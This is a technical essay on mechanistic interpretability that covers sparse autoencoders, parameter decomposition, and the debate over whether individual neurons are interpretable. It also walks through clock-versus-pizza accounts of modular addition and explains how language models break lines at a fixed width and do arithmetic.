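Suppose a network adds up the bits of a string and stores each bit in its own direction, and in every string a researcher studies, the last bit repeats the first. When both bits are 1, the penalty would be 2λ for two separate features and 1.41λ for one merged feature, "the first and last bits are 1". A sparse autoencoder would therefore merge them, even though the network has no such variable. On 10110, where the two bits differ, the network would still add correctly, but the merged feature would misdescribe its activations.

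The same arithmetic applies to properties that vary independently. If a network represents colour and shape separately, training an autoencoder on blue and red squares and circles would favour four combined features, such as "blue square", over separate features for colour and shape. Those four features would not show that later layers handle colour the same way whatever the shape.

Some structure in the activations is also a by-product of the calculation. A layer might use ten neurons to approximate x², while the next layer uses only the weighted sum of them that roughly equals x². A decomposition of the ten activations won't necessarily find this sum. It could instead return several other directions that look meaningful because each responds to some range of x.

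Researchers can address this problem by giving the method more information about the network. Transcoders already use some of this information, because they are trained to predict a layer's output, and describing patterns that the layer ignores doesn't improve the prediction. But a transcoder would also merge the first and last bits in the example, because the merged feature predicts the sum just as well on those strings. Researchers can also vary the data, train on several layers at once, or penalize a dictionary for changes it causes in the model's final output. Each of these rules out some wrong answers but doesn't guarantee the right one.

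Others defend using activations by arguing that weights alone have no meaning for safety, since the same weights could be harmless on one set of inputs and dangerous on another. Knowing every detail of how a classifier separates A from B is of little use to someone who doesn't know what A and B are.

A more pragmatic reply is to stop trying to find the network's true variables. In the exchange with Marks, a DeepMind researcher compared sparse autoencoders to clustering, a general way of finding patterns in unlabelled data, and said that they could still suggest hypotheses. Marks mostly agreed. He had been treating them as a sophisticated way of clustering activations, loosely connected to the mechanism, and he thought that if interpretability is ever to be useful, vague and approximate versions should already be useful. On this view, the objection is strongest against people who wanted a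 complete and exact list of what a model represents.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition avoids some of these problems by splitting up the weights, which are the same for every input. It writes a network's weight matrices as sums of simple pieces and tries to choose the pieces so that the network needs only a few of them for any given input. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 3) is the sum of two pieces, one with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0) and one with rows (0, 0) and (0, 3). On the input (5, 0), the output is (10, 0) with or without the second piece, so an explanation of that output can leave the second piece out.

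In a decomposition of this kind, the pieces must add up to the original weights, the output must stay nearly the same when researchers remove the pieces that an input supposedly doesn't need, and each piece must be simple. Often, each piece reads one direction and writes one direction. In the network that adds up five bits, the weights (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) already form a single piece of this kind. It reads the sum and would stay the same even if the first and last bits always matched in the data, so it is closer to an operation in an algorithm than to a feature.

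The method still depends partly on data, since researchers have to run inputs through the network to see which pieces matter. It also searches a much larger space, because a network has far more weights than activations.

Goodfire has applied a version called VPD to a language model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, notes that VPD found fewer active pieces in the feed-forward layers than those layers have neurons. If the layers were packing many separate calculations into a limited number of neurons, one would expect more pieces than neurons. Linsefors thinks typical transformers compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream, where space is scarcer, but not in their neurons, because compression in both places would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the compression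 saved.

### Are neurons already interpretable?

If Linsefors is right, researchers could study neurons directly and skip the learned dictionary. Other results also suggest this. On the 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, sparse-autoencoder features were no better than neurons for locating known variables. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that feed-forward neurons gave descriptions as sparse as those of autoencoders, and they built a method for tracing circuits from neuron to neuron.

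In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published in October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers, himself included, misread the classic evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In the best-known example, a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both share.

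He also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in the new one. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as one for all cars instead of several for different kinds, and did not save space by combining unrelated things in the same neuron.

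For language models, Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and calls them poles, because many modern neurons can activate strongly in either direction, with different effects. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures of jobs reflect how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

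In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Better models and tools may explain part of the difference between that result and the 90% figure, but the standard for calling a neuron interpretable has also changed. As Cammarata says, the 90% depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as a single job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic that also responds weakly to steam engines could be counted as having one job or two.

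The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic tests. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks called experts. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents investigate individual neurons and write descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

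*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It added "John" in both cases, although someone who looked only at the inputs would probably call it polysemantic. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

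Researchers can read concepts with the J-lens, which estimates how activations at an intermediate layer affect the output, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions are so noisy that they distort this average, so individual readings should be treated with some caution. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did.

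### Criticism of the neuron studies

The 2.9% result concerns a single model, but *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token.

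Even if every neuron in the largest model had a short and accurate description, an explanation of one token at this level of precision would have to cover 286,000 neurons. This result doesn't contradict Cammarata's claim, which is about how simple each neuron is. But it makes complete explanations of large models look much less practical, unless many neurons can share one explanation.

inneratom-ai also found that the figure for Goodfire's own model depends on the method of counting. Goodfire left one expert untouched because it is active on every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai had not yet repeated this check on the model that Goodfire used, and expected that it might come out differently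 there.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the results depend on. A description that works on ordinary text may fail on jailbreaks, gibberish or patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and researchers most need an explanation when a model does something unexpected. The post proposes a simple minimum standard: an explanation of a model's behaviour should tell people more than they would learn from reading the prompt. The 95% accuracy doesn't meet that standard by itself, since the comparison is with random text.

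*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

### What neurons represent and what they compute

Cammarata's 90% and the judge model's 95% accuracy are mainly about representation, because they concern which inputs activate a neuron. Shone and Dunlap's finding about unrelated concepts is about what a neuron contributes to later steps, which is part of a computation. The inputs that activate a feature may not show what it contributes. For example, Goodfire's feature 425104 was most active before the later years in a series, which suggests a comparison, but its effect on GPT-2's answer hardly depended on the other year in the supposed comparison.

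Ablating 92.2% of activations shows how much of the network an explanation can leave out, but not what the remaining neurons represent or how they work together. Tigges and colleagues' simulation test links what a neuron represents more closely to its effect. They removed a neuron's activations and substituted values that a model had predicted, token by token, from the neuron's written description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They also traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output. These local connections are the best evidence here about computation, and an algorithmic explanation would have to join many of them.

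Chiang and Cholak's hand-built counting network shows why it matters how neurons' outputs are combined. At position i, its first feed-forward layer has three neurons, which are active when the number of ones in the input is at least i, i + 1 and i + 2, respectively. These descriptions, together with how far the count exceeds each threshold, are enough to predict every activation perfectly. On 10110, all three neurons are most active at position 0, but they cancel out when the layer combines them, and only position 3, which equals the number of ones, is marked.

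If a researcher kept only the strongest of the three neurons at each position, the cancellation would fail. Positions 0 to 3 would hold 4/6, 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 instead of a single mark, and the network would output that the number of ones is even. Nobody knows how often trained networks rely on cancellation like this. When they do, a perfect description of each neuron still leaves out the cancellation that produces the answer.

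## Can two networks share features and run different algorithms?

Modular addition means adding two numbers a and b and keeping the remainder after division by p. With p = 12, 10 + 3 gives 1, as on a clock face. Parity is the case where p = 2. Small networks can learn modular addition, and researchers have found some that store the numbers in the same way but seem to combine them differently.

### Numbers on a circle

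Many of these networks place the numbers 0 to p − 1 on a circle. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network stores the point's coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa). For p = 12, a frequency of 1 gives the order of a clock face, while a frequency of 5 puts each number five hours past the one before. Adding two numbers means adding their angles. Because a full turn leads back to the same point, the network doesn't need a separate step to take the remainder.

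Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, recovered such a procedure from a one-layer transformer that they had trained to add modulo 113. It has three steps for each frequency:

1. The embeddings supply cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine these into the coordinates of the sum:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
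   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a + b − c)). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

The network adds up the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one frequency, the right answer would barely win. At frequency 14, for instance, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998, and the right answer scores 1. Over all five frequencies, with equal weights, that wrong answer scores only about 1.4 and the right one scores 5.

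### Evidence from weights, ablations and training

Nanda and colleagues first found this structure in the weights. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, and found that only six frequencies were strongly present in the embeddings, five of which later parts of the network used. The weights from the neurons to the output scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explained 93 to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations.

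Ablations supported the same account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, whereas removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activations made the network do worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

The third kind of evidence came from training. The network showed grokking, which means that it got the training examples right early but new examples only much later. At each stage, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the output and measured the loss on the training examples. This loss fell for the first 1,400 passes through the data, so the network was memorizing answers without these frequencies. The loss then rose over the next 8,000 passes, although the network still did badly on new examples. The network had therefore built up the procedure long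 before its performance on new examples suddenly improved.

This evidence is strong for the inputs and outputs of step 2, but less direct for the multiplication itself, the part later disputed.

### Multiplying or averaging

A transformer can multiply two quantities through attention, because attention weights depend on the input and multiply the value vectors. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023) compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights were fixed at 1, so that its attention layer could only add vectors. Both learned to add modulo 59 and placed the numbers on circles. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the ordinary transformer used Nanda's procedure, which they call the clock, and the other used a new one, which they call the pizza.

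The pizza procedure averages the two points on the circle. The coordinates of their midpoint are

(cos(wa) + cos(wb))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)

(sin(wa) + sin(wb))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · sin(w(a + b)/2)

The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre, at half the angle of a + b. Its distance from the centre is D = |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which depends only on the difference between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line, and these lines divide the disc into slices.

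The network still has to double the angle and treat both ends of the line alike. Absolute values do both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is always within 0.17 of cos 2t. The absolute value of the midpoint's first coordinate minus that of its second is roughly D cos(w(a + b)). The same calculation with axes turned by 45° gives roughly D sin(w(a + b)). Feed-forward layers can easily compute absolute values, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). With the same output weights as in the clock, the score for c is about D cos(w(a + b − c)).

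Take p = 12, frequency 1, a = 1 and b = 3. The two points are at 30° and 90°, with coordinates (0.87, 0.50) and (0, 1). The clock multiplies:

0.87 × 0 − 0.50 × 1 = −0.50

0.50 × 0 + 0.87 × 1 = 0.87

The result is the point at 120°, which stands for 4. The pizza averages the points instead and gets (0.43, 0.75), which is at 60° and 0.87 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 120° again, but with a weaker signal. Here are the scores for the answer 4 from four pairs whose sum is 4 modulo 12:

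| a and b | Difference | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0 and 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 11 and 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

These figures assume that the angle doubles exactly. With absolute values, the pizza algorithm's first three scores would be about a fifth lower, but 4 would still have the highest score.

In the last row, the two points are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 0 and 6 is also the centre, but their sum is different, so the pizza algorithm cannot determine either sum. With a prime modulus, no two points are exactly opposite, and points that are nearly opposite at one frequency can be close together at another. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network with one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, while the clock network got them all right.

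### Telling the two procedures apart

A list of features could easily omit this difference, because both networks have circles in their embeddings and output weights, and a probe could find the direction of a + b just before the output in either one. An attribution graph might omit it too, because it holds attention weights fixed and the clock's multiplication depends on attention weights that change with the input.

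Zhong and colleagues measured how much the score for the right answer depends on a − b. They divided the spread of this score among pairs with the same difference by its spread among all pairs. For a network that runs the pizza algorithm perfectly, the ratio is 0, since all pairs with the same difference get the same score. If the difference has no effect, the ratio is close to 1. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the ordinary transformer.

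Checking only how well a formula fits is a weaker test. With one circle left in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its output scores, but the clock formula still explained 75%. Someone who had only thought of the clock formula might have accepted it as a good approximation. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a similar problem with artificial data: the functions from either procedure explained 81% of the variance in data generated by the other.

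Zhong and colleagues also varied how much the attention weights could depend on the input. As this dependence increased, networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks needed more dependence before they switched. Architecture didn't fully determine the algorithm, since one wide transformer with ordinary attention also learned the pizza algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had clean circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left how these networks compute their answers for later work.

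### Two accounts of the same permutation networks

Modular addition is a group operation, in which any two actions combine into a third and every action can be undone. The 120 permutations of five objects also form a group. The networks in this dispute have a single hidden layer and combine only two permutations, whereas Li and colleagues' language models had to combine long sequences of them.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such networks use a generalized clock. On their account, the network represents permutations as matrices and multiplies the matrices for a and b. It then multiplies the result by the inverse of each candidate c's matrix and takes the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace is largest when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the clock's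 score. In the permutation network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, traces from two kinds of matrix explained 85% of the variance in the output scores.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up but reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that carry out simple tests, and no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the part of the network that computes whether the combined permutation is odd or even, where the "matrices" are just +1 and −1.

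One such test is whether the object at position 1 ends up at position 5. Suppose the first permutation moves it to position j, and the second moves whatever is at position m to position 5. The object ends up at position 5 exactly when j = m. A neuron can check this by giving the five positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 and subtracting the value for m from the value for j. If the result is positive, the neuron becomes active and lowers the scores of all permutations that move 1 to 5. A second neuron, with the signs reversed, does the same when the result is negative. Twenty-five tests, one for each pair of starting and final positions, are enough to identify any permutation.

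The set of all permutations that move 1 to 5 is a coset, which is where the paper's title comes from. On this account, only a result of zero means a match, so the sign of other results shouldn't matter. Stander and colleagues predicted that the loss would fall if they replaced the neurons' activation function with the absolute value, and it did.

The output scores can't easily settle this dispute. Suppose a network counts how many objects the combined permutation and a candidate c send to the same place. The correct candidate scores 5, and every other candidate scores at most 3. This count is also the trace of the permutation matrix that Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm would compute, because the matrix's diagonal has a 1 for each object that returns to its starting position. A network that runs position tests can therefore produce exactly the scores that seemed to indicate matrix multiplication.

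In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue that both papers described individual neurons correctly but not how they work together. They found that the matrices rearrange a small set of learned vectors. In the simplest case there are five vectors, one per object, and the network has neurons for all 25 pairs. The activations then follow the matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, and are also constant on cosets.

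To test this explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that uses it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network faster than trying every input. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks. A program based on cosets alone never guaranteed more than 0%, although this could partly reflect how they translated that explanation into a proof. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew did not fit the coset account, and got results in the same direction. Those interventions could have refuted the coset account but gave it little support. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks, even though all of them show both patterns that the earlier papers reported.

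### One abstract algorithm?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the apparently different solutions follow one template. The template is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which allows a calculation modulo 91 to be split into one modulo 7 and one modulo 13. For example, if a sum leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must equal 10 modulo 91.

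A neuron that follows a single wave can provide this kind of partial information. Modulo 66, a cosine wave of frequency 11 has the same value at 0, 6, 12 and 18, because it depends only on the remainder after division by 6. Modulo 67, which is prime, the values at those inputs are 1, 0.996, 0.982 and 0.961. The inputs no longer form an exact coset, but the neuron responds to them almost equally, and McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. In their template, each of several frequencies gives higher scores to an approximate coset that contains a + b, and the network adds up the scores. Only the right answer scores highly at every frequency. The clock and the pizza both fit this description, and Stander and colleagues' position tests use exact cosets in a similar way.

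The template makes predictions. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needs to grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found this growth in trained networks with learned embeddings. Networks trained modulo 66 also disproportionately learned frequencies that give exact cosets. But the template is flexible. The researchers originally expected networks to use the exact theorem, and generalized it after finding that networks often learned only one exact frequency alongside several inexact ones.

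McCracken and colleagues also question whether the clock network multiplies where Nanda and Zhong thought it did. In every architecture they tested, the input to a typical first-layer neuron was close to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined the models that Zhong and colleagues had published. For neurons of a single frequency, the inputs formed a disc in the clock network, as they do in the pizza network, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, neurons tended to respond most strongly when a equalled b, whether attention was fixed or ordinary. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock, as Zhong described it, does not arise naturally in practice.

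This is good evidence that the two networks start in much the same way. It is compatible with Zhong's differing ratios of 0.17 and 0.85, since two networks can begin with the same disc and process it differently afterwards. A high ratio also doesn't prove that a network multiplies. Zhong and colleagues found high ratios in feed-forward networks that receive the embeddings of a and b side by side. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that such networks keep the two circles separate, in four dimensions, but they count this as the same family of solutions because adding the two circles gives the disc.

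### How much detail counts?

Whether the clock and the pizza, as Zhong and colleagues define them, are the same algorithm depends on how one describes them:

| Description | Same for clock and pizza? |
|---|---|
| Adds a and b modulo p | Yes |
| Combines partial information from several frequencies | Yes |
| Multiplies coordinates, or averages them and takes absolute values | No |
| Uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | Not necessarily, even for two clocks |

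McCracken and colleagues compare their template to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a graph that programmers consider one algorithm regardless of how they store the list of nodes still to visit. A researcher can ignore the difference between multiplying and averaging when predicting how many frequencies a network will need for a larger modulus, but not when predicting which sums will fail with only one circle left, because the pizza algorithm, unlike the clock, has trouble with opposite points. Deciding what to ablate in a particular network requires knowing its actual frequencies, which Chughtai and colleagues found to vary with the random starting weights.

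Choosing a level doesn't settle every disagreement. Whether a given network multiplies or averages is a factual question at the third level, and Zhong's and Moisescu-Pareja's papers give different answers for the same trained model.

Networks can also share a procedure without sharing features. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a transformer that learned to multiply modulo a prime by using a clock for exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. The angles represent exponents instead of the numbers being multiplied, but the network still adds them. Conversely, networks can share features and use different procedures. The language model Llama-3.1-8B uses wave-like features for months and hours, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that it first computes an ordinary base-10 sum and then converts it to the right cycle. Finding circles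 in a network therefore doesn't establish which procedure it runs, so a researcher also has to find out how the network uses them.

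## Do large language models run procedures or collections of heuristics?

The networks that learned modular addition were small and did nothing else. Large language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text, along with thousands of other skills. For each skill, a model could learn a procedure, which applies the same steps to every input, or a collection of heuristics that each work only for some inputs. For example, a network could compute parity with a procedure that adds up the bits and tests whether the sum is odd. If it used heuristics instead, one might raise the score for the answer 1 when the input has exactly three ones, and the network would need many such rules.

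### Breaking lines at a fixed width

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so a model that continues such text has to predict where each line ends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published October 2025) explains how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

Predicting line breaks is harder than it looks, because the model's input doesn't include the number of characters in each token or the width of the page. One test prompt has lines of at most 50 characters, and its last line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should predict a line break. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits on the line.

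Gurnee and colleagues built an attribution graph for the aluminum prompt. Its features suggested three steps:

1. Count the characters in the current line, and find the line width from earlier lines.
2. Compare the two numbers to estimate how many characters remain.
3. Compare the remaining space with the length of the likely next word.

These steps form an algorithmic explanation that covers a wide range of inputs. The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line Haiku predicted the breaks correctly with high probability at every width.

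### Ten features on one curve

After layer 1, a linear probe explains 98.5% of the variance in the character count, but Gurnee and colleagues found that the model's representation of the count is more complicated than a single direction. Ten features respond to the count, each within its own range. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so two are active at most counts. The ranges get wider as the count increases.

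The researchers then averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions contained 95% of the variance among these 150 averages, which lie along a twisting curve. The ten features mark places along this curve, and the relative strength of two neighbouring features gives a position between them. A reconstruction from the ten features alone follows the curve closely, with slight kinks.

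Researchers call such a curve a feature manifold, which extends the usual idea of a feature as a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for whether a feature needs several dimensions. It does if no rotation or shift splits it either into two statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. A circle of weekdays passes this test, but latitude and longitude could fail it because they can vary independently. Engels and colleagues found circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by clustering the directions that sparse autoencoders had learned. Their interventions indicated that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to add days and months.

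A curve is a compromise between a straight line and a separate direction for each count. On a straight line, neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart unless the vectors for high counts were extremely long, and normalization would shrink those vectors. Placing all 150 counts at right angles to one another would take 150 dimensions. Packing the curve into six dimensions makes it ripple, so a probe for one count also responds faintly to certain counts much further along the curve.

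Two interventions support the claim that later layers use this subspace. Removing it from one early layer raised the model's loss considerably when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. In the aluminum prompt, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts. Making this replacement in only the subspace's six dimensions was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

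### Comparing two numbers by rotating a curve

The model represents the line width on a second curve, at the tokens that mark line breaks. It uses attention to compare the count with the width. A head scores an earlier position by multiplying the current vector by one learned matrix and the earlier vector by another, and taking the dot product of the results. In what Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, these matrices rotate the curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. For example, a count of 45 might line up with a width of 50. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when only a few characters remain on the line.

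Before the boundary head's rotation, the cosine similarity between count and width directions is at most about 0.25. In the head's space it reaches nearly 1, while a random head in the same layer shows almost no such alignment. One rotation works for all line widths, so the head doesn't need a separate rule for each.

A single boundary head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model therefore has several boundary heads, each with a different offset, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all distances in the relevant range.

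For the last step, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary can therefore separate cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real activations, in 91% of comparisons, this boundary ranked a position that needs a line break above one that doesn't. Some errors arise because the model predicts a different next word. Gurnee and colleagues think the full mechanism must be more complex, since it also has to handle words made of several tokens.

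### A procedure that starts with an estimate

Haiku estimates how many characters the current line contains. In the first two layers, several heads attend to the last line break for a certain number of tokens and then spread their attention over recent tokens. The amount of attention on the line break therefore indicates how many tokens the line contains. The heads' outputs convert this into characters, at about four per token, and add a correction if the recent tokens are unusually long or short. Probes for the character count after layer 1 have a typical error of about 5. Shaw and colleagues' hand-built parity program similarly uses the share of attention on a start token to count ones, but it gets an exact count.

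So the model follows a three-step procedure whose first step relies on a rule of thumb. Gurnee and colleagues used what they knew about the heads to look for inputs that would disrupt them. They noticed that some of the heads also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in listings of code changes. When they inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break. Someone who knew only the three steps would not have expected this, because they would have assumed that the count depends only on the characters in the line.

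The researchers call this a visual illusion. They also tried 180 two-character strings. Most changed the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79, and the few with large effects were mostly symbols from code. Strings that drew more attention away from the line breaks tended to have larger effects.

### The complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the features and the curve describe the same object. Apart from reconstruction error, the activations of the ten features determine a position on the curve, and vice versa. But the geometric description can be much simpler. It describes a boundary head with one rotation, while a description in terms of features has to list how strongly each count feature interacts with each width feature. With ten of each, that makes 100 interactions per head.

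A feature-level explanation can be true and still make a simple operation look like a large collection of special cases. This added complexity has been called a complexity tax. Goodfire's narrow features for GPT-2's "greater-than" task may be an example.

Even so, the researchers needed the features to find the curves. They had first tried to understand the behaviour with probes and patching alone, but made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for or where. For example, they hadn't expected the model to store the line width only at line breaks. Dozens of the features also seemed only vaguely related to line breaks until the team tested them on text wrapped at known widths.

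This approach also requires a quantity that researchers can measure and vary, such as a character count. A curve for a concept like harm is much harder to draw, and Gurnee and colleagues used only features for the parts of the task that involve meaning. They also left open how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines.

### A bag of heuristics for arithmetic

Researchers disagree more about addition. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied the four basic operations in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. They used patching to find the components that matter. In Llama3-8B, these components preserved 96% of the full model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where feed-forward layers in the second half of the model produce the answer.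 About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce it.

Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly each of these neurons responds to every pair of numbers. One neuron active for 226 − 68 responds whenever the result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Another kind of neuron responds when the first number is even. Each neuron slightly raises the score of the right answer, 158, and together they make it the highest. The researchers defined such types by inspecting the plots, then assigned 91% of the most important neurons to them. They assigned a neuron to a type only if its most activating prompts overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts to which that type's heuristic applies.

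They then removed all the neurons of one heuristic type at a time. Accuracy on prompts where that heuristic applies fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other prompts fell less. In a second test, they chose a prompt, worked out which heuristics should apply to it, and removed some of the matching neurons. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, both late in training and at the earliest stage when the model was good at arithmetic. The heuristics therefore don't seem to have replaced an earlier algorithm.

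The collection of heuristics sometimes produces wrong answers. The prompts the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, so a lack of heuristics doesn't seem to explain the errors. However, the matching neurons on the failed prompts gave slightly less total support to the right answer.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a very different conclusion when they studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

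They found that the models represent a number a as a combination of a straight line and four circles:

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call the whole structure a generalized helix. They propose that the models add numbers with the clock algorithm, which adds the angles on each circle. Here is how that would work for 36 + 59:

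| Part of the helix | 36 | 59 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle with period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | the answer is odd |
| Circle with period 5 | 72° | 288° | 360° = 0° | it is a multiple of 5 |
| Circle with period 10 | 216° | 324° | 540° = 180° | it ends in 5 |
| Circle with period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | its last two digits are 95 |
| Line | 36 | 59 | 95 | its approximate size |

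To test the helix representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with its first number changed, then patched in the helix's values for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21. Patching in the model's real activations raised it by 8.34, and a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

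In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for both numbers to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough to complete 80% of the prompts. Replacing the inputs to these neurons with fitted combinations of straight lines and waves preserved roughly 75% of the performance.

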